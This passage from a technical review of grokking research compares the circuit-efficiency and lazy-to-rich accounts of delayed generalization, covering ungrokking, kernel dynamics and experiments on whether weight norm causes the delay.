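In the simulation, the memorizing circuit grew at once. The generalizing circuit became noticeable only around step 2,500, then replaced the memorizing one, and both the test loss and the total norm fell. Raising the generalizing circuit's P to 4 kept it from growing. Giving both circuits the same starting values made the test loss fall together with the training loss. But the simulation has all three conditions built in, so it can't show that real networks meet them.

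### Why memorizing becomes more expensive

Suppose we add one example to the training set of a network that already fits its data. If the network generalizes, it already gives the right answer, so its weights need not change. If it has only memorized, it will usually get the new example wrong and need extra weight norm to correct this. The norm needed for memorizing therefore grows with the number of examples, while the norm needed for generalizing stays the same. Memorizing a handful of examples must take little norm, so the two norms should be equal at some dataset size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

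The weight norms in the following table are invented. They are √D for memorizing D examples at a fixed logit size and 40 for generalizing, regardless of D.

| Training examples | Norm to memorize | Norm to generalize | Generalizing share of total strength, κ = 1.2 | Generalizing share, κ ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 40 | 11% | 0% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 40 | 50% | undetermined |
| 3,600 | 60 | 40 | 77% | 100% |
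| 6,400 | 80 | 40 | 89% | 100% |

The shares come from a theorem in the paper's appendix that gives the circuit strengths that minimize the loss plus the penalty. The most efficient circuit gets all the strength if κ is 2 or more, but if κ is below 2, every circuit gets some, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), which is P⁻³ for κ = 1.2. With 6,400 examples, memorizing takes twice the norm of generalizing, so the generalizing circuit ends up eight times as strong as the memorizing one.

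These shares do not depend on the amount of weight decay. Changing that amount affects how large the logits become and how long training takes, but not which circuit is more efficient, so the critical dataset size should not change. This assumes that κ is the same for both circuits. If κ differed, which circuit is more efficient could depend on the size of the logits, which depends on weight decay.

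The model also suggests that partial generalization should be rare. A test answer is right when the generalizing circuit is stronger than the memorizing one, so test accuracy in the table would jump from 0% to 100% at 1,600 examples, even for κ = 1.2. Intermediate accuracy requires the circuits' relative strength to vary across test examples.

### Testing the predictions

Varma and colleagues ran their main tests with one-layer transformers on addition mod 113. To measure how much weight norm memorizing requires, they trained networks on random labels, where there is no rule to learn. To measure the same for generalizing, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that the circles accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. At a given logit size, the networks trained on random labels needed more norm as the number of examples grew, while the generalizing networks needed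 the same norm at every dataset size. Results varied widely across random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

The results match the prediction, but the generalizing networks all had large training sets. It is an extrapolation to assume that the norm they need is also constant near the critical size, where the comparison matters most. One author also said in an online discussion that they had expected logits to grow as a fixed power of the norm, as in the simulation, and that the measurements seemed to contradict this.

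If memorizing is more efficient than generalizing below the critical size, a network that already generalizes should stop generalizing when it continues training on fewer examples than that. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". They trained networks on the full table and then on subsets of seven sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, with ten seeds per size. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Final test accuracy was poor for the smallest subsets and rose sharply with subset size, and the curves for different weight decays almost coincided. They repeated the experiment on other modular and permutation tasks, and the transition did not depend on weight decay for most of these either.

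Networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is a special case in which removing training examples was enough to cause the loss. The efficiency account predicted both the sharp threshold and the independence from weight decay. A weakness of the design is that the networks had first trained on the full table, so every later test example had once been a training example. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore be ordinary forgetting of memorized answers, although this would not explain the sharp threshold.

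In "semi-grokking", a network trained on a dataset near the critical size generalizes late and only partially. To find it, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six ended with clear semi-grokking, and the paper shows one run that reached 83% test accuracy. Others paused at an intermediate accuracy before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, or 12% of the table, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs (passes through the training set) and stayed there for 10 million more. Then the weight norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network learned a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the one before.

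Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking, since the theory is also consistent with every run generalizing fully or not at all. The two experiments also gave different critical sizes. Networks that had already generalized kept about 70% test accuracy with 800–1,000 examples, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. If only the efficiency of the final solution mattered, the starting point would make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an "oversimplified concept", because initialization and training affect which circuits a network finds.

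### Two explanations of the minimum amount of data

In the effective theory, a network needs enough examples to determine where its embeddings must lie, about 40% of the pairs in the ten-number toy model. In the efficiency account, a network can memorize even when the data determine the rule, if the dataset is small enough that memorizing it requires a smaller weight norm than implementing the rule.

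Ungrokking favours the efficiency account over the effective loss as a description of what moves the embeddings. Evenly spaced embeddings on a line satisfy every equation that any subset of the data implies, so the effective loss and its gradient are both zero. If the effective loss governed the embeddings, they should therefore stay in place however many examples are removed. In the efficiency account, weight decay makes the network abandon this solution once memorizing the remaining examples takes a smaller weight norm. Ungrokking doesn't show that the amount of information in the data is irrelevant, because a network may need enough data to determine the rule and still more before memorizing takes the larger norm.

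A rough count for addition mod 113 suggests how far apart these two amounts could be. Two examples with the same answer give one equation, so D examples spread over 113 answers give about D − 113 equations. It takes 111 equations to determine the positions of 113 numbers, apart from a shift and a stretch. In principle, 224 examples are therefore enough, though a random sample needs somewhat more to include every number. Yet test accuracy had already fallen to about 70% with 800–1,000 examples. The count is only a rough guide because the theory's equations do not apply to modular addition without changes.

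Varma and colleagues also say that the effective theory cannot explain semi-grokking. This claim is too strong, because an incomplete set of parallelograms gives partial accuracy in the toy model. However, the run that stayed near 55% accuracy and then generalized after a sudden drop in norm fits a change of circuit better than the gradual fading of a distortion.

Varying the size of the network also helps separate the explanations, because the effective theory's equations depend only on the training pairs. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition mod 113, with 11 seeds per setting. Networks of width 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while networks of width 32 needed 4,000. This difference is easier to explain if the minimum number of examples depends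 on the relative efficiency of two solutions, but the efficiency argument does not itself predict that wider networks need less data.

Training time complicates these comparisons. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports a minimum of about 25% of the pairs for modular addition and subtraction, in runs of up to 30,000 steps. In the semi-grokking experiment, a network generalized from 12% of the pairs, but only after about 18 million epochs. A minimum measured in short runs may therefore be the amount of data below which generalization takes longer than the run.

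Singh and colleagues also lowered the minimum to 20% of the pairs by distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's output probabilities as well as from the correct answers. The teacher had grokked the same operation modulo 113, and the student learned it modulo 107. This result fits both explanations, because the teacher's probabilities contain extra information and also give the student more to memorize.

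*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) takes a different approach to the threshold, arguing that the training data determine whether generalizing and memorizing solutions exist as local optima, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement. Near the critical amount of data, a small learning rate led to generalizing solutions more often than a large one. The efficiency account compares only the efficiency of the final solutions, which does not depend on the learning rate, so it cannot explain this result without an additional claim about how training reaches them.

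### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Before the efficiency paper, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found signs of two competing mechanisms in individual neurons. Their task was sparse parity, with three relevant inputs out of 40. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples, using weight decay and five random seeds. At different points in training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, stopping before the network's predictions changed.

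While the network was only fitting the training data, its predictions depended on a large share of the neurons. When it generalized, this number fell to six or eight in every run. These neurons had about the same average norm as the others until shortly before the transition, when their norms grew rapidly and those of the rest decayed. A simple solution uses eight neurons, one for each combination of the three relevant inputs, and a solution with six can also be constructed. A four-neuron solution exists too, but the network didn't learn it in any run.

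Merrill and colleagues' result shows, on another task, that a generalizing mechanism can grow inside a network while the memorizing one declines. But they did not test efficiency, because they measured norms and predictions rather than how large the logits were for a given norm. They also used hinge loss, which is zero once the right answer leads by a fixed margin, so it does not keep pushing the logits up. The efficiency argument could still apply to the norm needed to reach that margin.

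They also found that the dense network was "not exactly memorizing". In a separate experiment, a transformer learning addition answered some unseen pairs correctly before it grokked. Its accuracy matched the share of test pairs that appeared in the training set in reverse order, so it had probably learned that a + b = b + a. A network trained on random labels can't use this rule for pairs whose reverse has a different label. Memorizing real sums may therefore take less weight norm than the random-label networks of Varma and colleagues suggest.

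### What the account adds to the weight norm

In the efficiency account, the generalizing solution has a smaller norm because it does not need additional weights for each training example. In *Omnigrok*, the network generalizes because its norm has shrunk to a suitable range. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the efficiency account as the converse, in which the network first finds an efficient circuit and weight decay can then reduce the norm without harming accuracy. The efficiency account also suggests why the norm falls less during the plateau than the shrinking-norm formula implies: the gradient of the training loss maintains the weights that memorization needs.

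One run that Varma and colleagues followed in detail only partly fits this order. The weight norm peaked at about step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. From then until step 1,500, the norm fell while the logits of both circuits grew, so memorization was also becoming more efficient. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. Varma and colleagues caution that their method of separating the circuits tends to overstate the generalizing one.

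Measurements of the weights agree with the claim that generalizing takes less norm, but they do not support a fixed norm threshold. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) recorded a measure of weight size at memorization and again after grokking, in networks with p = 97 and ten seeds per weight decay. At a decay of 1, it fell on average from 2,648 to 266. At a decay of 0.1, it fell from 13,419 to 1,942. At a decay of 2, it was 599 at memorization, although only three of the ten networks went on to generalize. A memorizing network can therefore have smaller weights than a generalizing one trained with weaker decay. This is consistent with the efficiency account, which compares the efficiency of circuits under the same conditions and does not require a particular norm.

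*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds evidence from different learning rules. On modular addition, standard backpropagation led to grokking with most of the optimizers tried. Feedback alignment, which passes errors backwards through fixed random weights, fitted the training data, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. At the end of training, the networks that failed to grok had more norm left in directions that did not affect their training outputs, with no overlap between the two groups across nine configurations with three seeds each. Adding an orthogonal component to the weight updates prevented grokking when the component stayed fixed, but not when it changed or faded. These results suggest that weight decay has to remove unused weights before a network can generalize, but they do not measure how efficient the network's circuits are.

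The weight norm may not be the right measure of efficiency, since rescaling two layers can change it without changing any output. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) instead uses the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary around a solution without changing the loss much. This coefficient does not depend on how one parametrizes the function. When two solutions fit the training data about equally well, Bayesian learning favours the one with the smaller coefficient, and this advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. The paper's exact formulas are for shallow networks with quadratic activations, and ordinary gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so this is a possible extension of the efficiency account and not yet a replacement.

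Varma and colleagues regard the dependence on weight decay as the main limitation of their account, because networks can also grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits for some other reason, and that weight decay adds to this effect. Singh and colleagues claim to have refuted explanations based on weight decay, because their distilled networks generalized without it while the norm increased. But the networks they trained without distillation needed weight decay to grok within 15,000 steps. A rising norm is also consistent with efficiency if the logits rise faster. Chou and colleagues point to a harder case, in which Kumar and colleagues observed grokking on modular addition with no weight decay and a rising norm. The account has no tested explanation for why the generalizing circuit takes over in such a run.

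Networks can also lose the ability to generalize even when the training data don't change. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports such a loss after about ten million steps without weight decay, which the efficiency account does not predict. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, observed a loss of generalization in a language model with 11.5 million weights. At step 925, the model chose "she" after a girl's name in 94% of new test sentences, but by step 3,500 it almost never did. Whether the model kept this rule depended on how often the training text supported it. A general preference for "he" replaced the rule, rather than memorized examples, so the case only partly resembles ungrokking.

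### Why the generalizing circuit is slow

The third condition, slow learning, is the least explained. In the simulation, Varma and colleagues produce it by choosing a small starting value. They accept that large initial weights may cause it on tasks like MNIST, but expect another cause on modular arithmetic, where networks grok even with standard initial weights. In an online discussion, one co-author said he did not know why large weights should slow the generalizing circuit in particular. The account also does not explain why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

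However, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured these speeds in two-layer transformers of many sizes, trained on half the table for modular division, with ten primes and ten seeds per setting. It compared the time a network took to generalize with the time the same network needed to memorize an equivalent amount of random labels. Small networks generalized before they would have finished memorizing, and showed no delay. Larger networks memorized much faster, and above a threshold size all ten seeds grokked. Across primes, the size at which the two times were equal predicted the order of these thresholds almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.988), although grokking began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted.

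Some small networks had enough estimated capacity to memorize the whole training set and still generalized immediately. This supports the third condition, because grokking required networks to memorize faster than they generalized, not just to be able to memorize. The high correlation is partly expected, since the time to generalize appears on both sides of the comparison. It mainly shows that the time to fit random labels is a good guide to the time to fit real training data, and it does not explain what slows generalization.

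*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) looks for the reason in how the network's features change during training. It proves that a network whose features stay almost fixed must train on a constant fraction of the modular addition table to generalize, however large the table is. Networks that change their features can generalize from far less data, and the paper's experiments show that gradient descent with regularization can eventually find such solutions.

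## The lazy-to-rich account

Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking may occur because a network's features change late in training. A network with nearly fixed features cannot learn modular addition from a small fraction of the addition table, so it would not generalize until its features change. On this account, the weight norm need not fall before a network generalizes.

### Training with nearly fixed features

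For small changes of the weights, one can replace a network f(w, x), with weights w and input x, by its first-order expansion around the initial weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for x. In this approximation it stays fixed during training, so its entries act as fixed features of x, and training only changes how much each feature contributes to the output. The output is linear in the weights, though it can still be nonlinear in x. Training is lazy as long as the approximation is good, and rich once the gradients change to suit the task.

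The neural tangent kernel (NTK) consists of the products of these gradients for all pairs of inputs,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

A small training step that corrects the output for x′ also changes the output for x, in proportion to K(x, x′). Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of outputs across the training examples. If K is constant and the loss is squared error, the error along each eigenvector shrinks at a rate given by its eigenvalue. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, whether or not they are related to the rule behind the labels.

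Training stays lazy if the weights barely have to move. Consider a network with a single weight, f = s(w² − w₀²), where s is the output scale and w₀ is the initial weight. To raise its output from 0 to 1, it must reach w² = w₀² + 1/s. By then its kernel, 4s²w², has grown by a fraction 1/(sw₀²). With s = 1 and w₀ = 1, the kernel doubles. Raising s to 100 limits the growth to 1%, because a tiny change in the weight is enough. Raising w₀ to 10 instead has the same effect.

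Kumar and colleagues list four ways to make real networks lazier: greater width, larger initial weights, smaller target values, and multiplying the output by a large constant s. They mostly vary s, which they call the laziness parameter. To keep runs comparable, they subtract the network's initial output and divide the learning rate by s², so that early training proceeds at the same speed for every s.

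### A task that suits the initial kernel badly

Their main example is a regression task with the target y = ½(β·x)², which depends only on the part of the input that lies along an unknown direction β. The network has one hidden layer of N units with fixed output weights,

f(x) = (s/N) Σ φ(w_i · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²,

and it learns by plain gradient descent without weight decay.

The parameter ε determines how well the initial kernel suits the task, because the target is purely quadratic while φ is nearly linear when ε is small. If the inputs have d independent normal components with variance 1/d, the initial kernel is x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)². Its eigenvalue is 1/d for linear functions and 2ε²/d² for most quadratic ones. (The paper's main text has ε in place of ε², but its derivation gives the square.) A fixed kernel needs roughly 1/λ examples to learn a function with eigenvalue λ. For d =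 100 and ε = 1, this is about 100 examples for a linear function and 5,000 for a quadratic one. A network that can turn its weight vectors towards β needs far fewer examples to learn the quadratic target, and the number grows only in proportion to d.

On this account, grokking should occur at intermediate amounts of data, where the initial features are not good enough but the network can still learn better ones. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern. With 50 examples, the network fitted the training data but never generalized. With 120 it generalized late, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

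In this model, the test loss splits exactly into three terms: an error in the overall size of the output, the misalignment between the hidden weights and β, and any linear function left in the output. During the grokking run, the test loss first rose as the linear term grew, because the initial kernel favours linear functions. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights began to align with β, the linear term shrank, and the test loss fell.

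A larger s lengthened the delay, and a small s removed it. In the limit of very large s, the network would keep its poor first solution forever. A smaller ε also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, since a network with unsuitable features has to replace them.

For tasks without such a parameter, Kumar and colleagues measured how well the labels y match the initial kernel K₀ by yᵀK₀y/(‖K₀‖‖y‖²). To vary this alignment, they took random inputs and used one of the kernel's eigenvectors as the labels. With the first eigenvector the network generalized at once, with the 70th it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized from the data it had. The architecture and the laziness parameter were the same each time, so a poor match between the labels and the initial features can by itself produce a delay.

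The initial kernel is also poorly suited to modular addition, in this case because of a symmetry. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so randomly renaming the numbers doesn't change how it trains. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi and colleagues derive their lower limit on the training fraction from this symmetry. They also prove that the kernel of a moderately wide two-layer network can fit the training data perfectly, so lazy training can produce the memorization phase.

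Mohamadi and colleagues' positive result is that networks that fit the data while keeping their largest weight small can generalize from a fraction of the table that shrinks as p grows, roughly as p^(−1/3) in the usual classification task. They chose this measure of size instead of the weight norm because Adam tends to limit the largest weight. In their two-layer networks, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training data, and then changed drastically. Smaller initial weights removed the delay.

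### Grokking while the norm rises

Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on addition mod 23, using 90% of the pairs, squared loss and plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network generalized after it had fitted the training data, even though its weight norm increased during training. The norm also rose in the polynomial task. These runs contradict any explanation in which the norm must fall before a network can generalize.

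The delay on modular addition was short, though. In a run of this type, training accuracy became perfect after about 2,000 epochs and the network generalized after 3,000 to 4,000. That barely passes the 1,000-step threshold that Liu and colleagues use to define grokking. The training loss was still about 0.06 when training accuracy became perfect, and it continued to fall towards zero. Reducing this remaining loss could therefore change the network's features without weight decay.

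Nanda and colleagues' transformer, trained on 30% of the pairs, did not grok without regularization. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps networks leave lazy training. A network stays lazy only if its weights move in a coordinated way that leaves the kernel unchanged, and decay disturbs this by shrinking all the weights at once. They cite a proof by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that the kernel changes at a rate proportional to the weight decay, which would explain why the delay is inversely proportional to the decay. They describe this part of their argument as speculative.

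### Varying the output scale and the norm separately

On this account, the enlarged initial weights in *Omnigrok* lead to grokking because they make training lazy. If so, making training lazier by other means should have the same effect, even if the initial norm stays fixed. In the two-layer network for the polynomial task, Kumar and colleagues varied the output scale s and the initialization scale α. The product α²s largely determined both the final test loss and how far the weights moved relative to their initial size. The one-weight example behaves the same way, since its kernel grows by 1/(sw₀²).

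They then returned to three tasks from earlier papers. On MNIST, where *Omnigrok* had produced grokking by enlarging the weights, reducing s to 0.0001 removed the delay without changing the initial norm. Adjusting s also removed or lengthened the delay in *Omnigrok*'s task of imitating a teacher network. In the one-layer transformer for modular addition, the delay almost vanished at s = 0.15.

Another experiment on the transformer varied both laziness (s) and weight decay. With s = 0.5 and a decay of 1, the delay was long. Raising the decay to 5 removed the delay, and raising s to 1.4 with the decay still at 5 brought it back.

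These results are good evidence that the initial norm is not the only cause of the delay. But Kumar and colleagues kept the norm the same only at initialization, so changing s may also have altered how the norm developed during training. In the transformer, which uses cross-entropy loss, s also multiplies the logits before the softmax, so the experiment cannot show whether the delay depends on the features or on the logit scale.

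The teacher task is weaker evidence for either account. When Kumar and colleagues plotted the accuracy of a single run with different tolerances for a correct answer, grokking appeared with some tolerances but not others. The training and test losses fell together throughout.

It is also uncertain whether the transformer is ever lazy. Mohamadi and colleagues report that simple transformers leave the kernel regime only after fitting the training data. When Kumar and colleagues compared the loss of a one-layer transformer with that of its first-order expansion, the two losses quickly diverged, even though the network grokked. They attribute the divergence to weight decay and note that the weight norm also rises sharply early in such runs. They conclude that a change from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary. The two groups used different measures,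 so their reports do not directly contradict each other. Still, support for the account is weakest for the transformer, which is the network researchers have studied most.

### When the kernel phase ends

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that a long lazy phase can end abruptly. They consider homogeneous networks, whose output grows by a factor c^L when one multiplies all weights by c. Training starts from weights αθ₀, where θ₀ is fixed and α is large, and the weight decay λ is small but not zero. The change comes at about

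t = (1/λ) ln α.

As before, t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

The proof treats the size and direction of the weights separately. During the first phase, decay shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt)θ₀, so the norm falls sharply while the direction hardly changes. Because the output is multiplied by (αe^(−λt))^L, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the training data. In a network with L = 2 and α = 100, the required change is on the order of 1/10,000 at the start, 1/100 when the scale has fallen to 10, and 1 when the scale has fallen to 1. The first-order expansion fails at that last point, and solving αe^(−λt) = 1 for t gives the formula.

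Until shortly before this time, the network gives the same answers as the largest-margin linear classifier on its initial NTK features. Shortly afterwards, its weights come close to a solution that maximizes the whole network's margin for a given weight norm. In regression, the early solution fits the data with the smallest change to the initial features' coefficients, and the late one is a solution with a small weight norm. Lyu and colleagues show that the late solutions satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, which does not guarantee that they are the best ones. The change is sharp in the sense that, for any small fraction c, it falls between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times the predicted time once α is large enough.

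The formula has the same form as ln(w₀/w_c)/γ in *Omnigrok*, and both describe a norm that shrinks exponentially. In *Omnigrok*, the norm shrinks into a range where test loss is low, while for Lyu and colleagues it shrinks until the network can no longer fit the data without changing its features. Lyu and colleagues also object, as readers of *Omnigrok* did, that a network can represent the same classifier at very different norms.

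They tested the theory on a task where both solutions are known, filling in the multiplication table of the numbers 0 to 96 from 5% of its entries. The model writes the table as a difference of two matrix products, UUᵀ − VVᵀ. The kernel solution gets the given entries right and puts zero almost everywhere else. A small-norm solution can recover the whole table because each row is a multiple of the same list. With α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, the model fitted the given entries in about ten steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million. The formula gives ln 10/(0.1 × 0.0001), or 230,000 steps, which is within a factor of about four of the observed time even though 10 is not a large value of α.

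The late solution can be worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, built from squared weights, whose early solution uses all inputs a little and whose late solution tends to rely on only a few. When only three of 100,000 inputs mattered, the model grokked from 256 examples. On a task that suited the early solution, it first reached 100% test accuracy and then fell to nearly 50%, a drop they call "misgrokking". Rich training therefore leads to late generalization only if the solution it favours suits the task.

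The proofs require a smooth activation function, a network whose initial output is zero, and gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps. ReLU is not smooth, but a two-layer ReLU network behaved similarly on addition mod 97 with 40% of the pairs as training data. It fitted them within a million steps and generalized after about ten million. Increasing α from 1 to 100 lengthened the delay, as did reducing the weight decay. Without weight decay, the network still reached perfect test accuracy, but gradually. Weight decay therefore makes the transition sharp in these networks, and something else must be able to cause generalization.

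### What changes the features after fitting

The theorem gives the time at which lazy training ends but explains little about how the useful features then form. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher and colleagues propose that weight decay prevents the network from fitting the data completely and that the remaining error gradually reshapes the kernel.

They study homogeneous networks with squared loss and a penalty on the squared weights. The error in the output, f − y, is σ. Let 𝒩 be the constant by which the loss multiplies half the sum of the squared errors, and let γ = λ/𝒩 be the decay relative to that constant. Two effects act on the part of the output that lies along the jth eigenvector of the kernel. The loss pulls it towards its target y_j at a rate set by the eigenvalue Λ_j, while weight decay shrinks it at the rate Lγ. If the kernel is constant, they balance at

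σ_j = −[Lγ/(Λ_j + Lγ)] y_j.

The network fits strongly represented patterns almost completely and weakly represented ones only partly. For L = 2, an eigenvalue of 98γ leaves 2% of the target as error, and an eigenvalue of 2γ leaves 50%. Training accuracy can still be 100%, because the right answer only needs the highest score.

In a real network the kernel can change, and the remaining error is one of the forces that change it. The full equations involve every pair of examples, so Pracher and colleagues follow a single pattern from the Fourier solution of modular addition, one of the sine or cosine waves from which the network builds its circles. Let Λ now be the strength of the kernel along this pattern, and let σ and y be the error and the target along it. For a network with one hidden layer, L = 2 and

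dσ/dt ≈ −(Λ + 2γ)σ − 2γy,
dΛ/dt ≈ −aσ − 2γΛ.

The first equation describes fitting, as before. In the second, decay weakens the kernel while the error strengthens it. The coupling a measures how much correcting the output along the pattern also raises the network's sensitivity along that pattern. When the target is positive, the output falls short of it and σ is negative, so the term −aσ makes Λ grow if a is positive.

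Fitting is fast, so σ soon reaches the value that balances the first equation for the current Λ. Inserting this value into the second gives

dΛ/dt ≈ 2γ[ay/(Λ + 2γ) − Λ].

The whole right-hand side is multiplied by γ, because weaker decay leaves a smaller error to drive the growth. The number of steps is t/(𝒩η), where η is the learning rate, so the slow phase takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). For weak decay, one can drop 2γ inside the brackets and solve the equation by hand. The time for Λ to grow from Λ₀ to a level Λ_g at which the network generalizes is then

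steps ≈ [1/(4ηλ)] ln[(ay − Λ₀²)/(ay − Λ_g²)].

A network whose kernel already favours the pattern starts with a larger Λ₀ and generalizes sooner. Stronger weight decay lowers the highest value Λ can reach. Above a certain decay strength, Λ stays below Λ_g, so the network never generalizes. Even stronger decay prevents the network from fitting the training data.

The theory makes considerable approximations. It follows one pattern and ignores that pattern's interaction with all the others. It also treats a as constant and positive, although the network's homogeneity implies neither property. The equations require squared loss and training by gradient flow on the full training set. Pracher and colleagues replace test accuracy with a single threshold, Λ_g. A sharp rise in accuracy then means that many test examples need about the same kernel strength, while the kernel itself changes smoothly.

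*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, by Yuandong Tian, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In a two-layer network, the output layer first fits the training data using the random hidden features. If weight decay is small, the gradient that then reaches the hidden layer is proportional to the decay. Each hidden unit independently increases an "energy" that measures how well its output matches the labels. For modular addition with an odd modulus and squared activations, every local maximum of this energy is a wave of a single frequency. Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on addition mod 71, using 15 random seeds. They grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

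This conflicts with the no-decay run of Kumar and colleagues only if decay is the sole source of remaining error. With γ = 0, the equations for σ and Λ still let the kernel grow, but only until the network has fitted the pattern. In Kumar's run, a noticeable training loss remained when training accuracy became perfect, so slow fitting may have provided the remaining error that decay provides elsewhere. Tian also finds a useful gradient at the start of training, before the output layer has fitted the data. Initializing the output weights to zero makes this gradient cleaner, and it sped up feature learning by up to ten times in deeper networks with little data.

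### Two grids of trained networks

Pracher and colleagues tested the predicted timing by training thousands of networks on 368 of the 529 pairs in addition mod 23. The last row of the table is calculated from the boundaries they fitted between memorization and grokking.

| | Two-layer ReLU network | One-block transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grid (learning rates × decays) | 84 × 90 = 7,560 networks | 42 × 45 = 1,890 networks |
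| Training steps | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Homogeneous | yes | no |
| Test accuracy that marks the transition | 10% | 80% |
| Learning rate × decay × steps at the boundary | about 2.6 | about 1.0 |

In both grids, the number of steps to the transition was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ) among the networks that grokked. The boundary between memorization and grokking followed the same relation at weak decay. On logarithmic axes, the boundary's slope for the two-layer network was −1.17, where exact inverse proportionality would give −1. The transformer has biases, normalization and attention, so the theory does not strictly apply to it, but it showed the same overall pattern. All networks of one type used the same random seed and training pairs, so the grids do not measure variation between seeds.

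The grids support the timing much better than the mechanism. Pracher and colleagues inferred Λ₀ and Λ_g from the boundary itself rather than measuring Λ in the grids. The fitted values are 0.92818 and 0.92849 in scaled units, a difference of about 0.03%. Taken literally, these values would mean the kernel barely has to grow, but Pracher and colleagues call them effective coordinates and say the fit cannot determine how much the kernel grows. They also needed an extra factor of about 25 to match the observed times, and they acknowledge that models with fixed features show the same 1/(ηλ) timing.

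More direct evidence comes from measuring the kernel of a network trained on addition mod 97. Wave patterns in the kernel grew stronger between steps 3,000 and 20,000, largely after training accuracy had stopped rising. This agrees with the theory, but it comes from a single run and does not show that the growing patterns caused the network to generalize.

Pracher and colleagues therefore also manipulated the kernel. They trained 40 pairs of networks, each pair with the same initial weights and data. For the first 3,000 steps, they trained one network in each pair with an added penalty that pushed its kernel towards that of a trained teacher network. Without the penalty, the networks reached 50% test accuracy after 20,200 steps on average. With it, they took about 13,500 steps, even though the penalty had ended more than 10,000 steps earlier. The result supports the prediction that a better-aligned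 kernel shortens the delay. But part of the gain may come from extra information in the teacher's kernel about how the 97 answers relate to one another, which the student would otherwise have had to learn from its training data.

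## Whether the weight norm causes the delay

Discussions of grokking often fail to separate three claims about the weight norm. The threshold claim is that a network generalizes only once its norm reaches a particular value. The speed claim is that a network can generalize at many norms, but the norm determines how long this takes. The by-product claim is that the norm changes along with the real cause but has no effect of its own.

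Ordinary training can hardly distinguish the threshold claim, the speed claim and the claim that the norm is only a by-product, because all three are consistent with the norm falling just as the network generalizes. Their predictions differ when an experimenter holds the norm fixed above its usual value. The network should then never generalize if the threshold claim is right, generalize later than usual if the speed claim is right, and generalize at the usual time if the norm is only a by-product. The norm could also act through some other quantity that it controls. In that case, changing that quantity at a fixed norm should also change the delay.

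### Networks that generalize while the norm rises

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, found grokking on real data with cross-entropy loss, outside the range of norms expected under the weight-norm account. According to Truong and colleagues, the tasks included handwritten digits and film reviews, and networks grokked even without weight decay, while their weight norm increased. Golechha concluded that the norm usually correlates with grokking but does not cause it, and proposed three measures that correlate better, including the share of inactive units.

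Prakash and Martin describe a run of this kind in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a three-layer MLP on 1,000 MNIST images with squared loss and no weight decay, after multiplying the standard initial weights by 8. According to *Omnigrok*, such a network starts with a norm far above the Goldilocks zone and has no weight decay to reduce it. Its training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and its test accuracy then rose quickly and peaked at about a million steps. The norm increased throughout. By ten million steps, test accuracy had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy was still perfect. With a weight decay of 0.01, the norm stayed lower and test accuracy dropped only slightly after its peak.

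This run contradicts the threshold claim, since the network generalized without its norm falling. It is weaker evidence against the speed claim, because Prakash and Martin did not test whether the same network would generalize sooner at a lower fixed norm. They also computed Golechha's three measures, which followed the first rise in test accuracy but gave no clear sign of the later collapse. So a better correlation with grokking does not prove that a measure causes it either.

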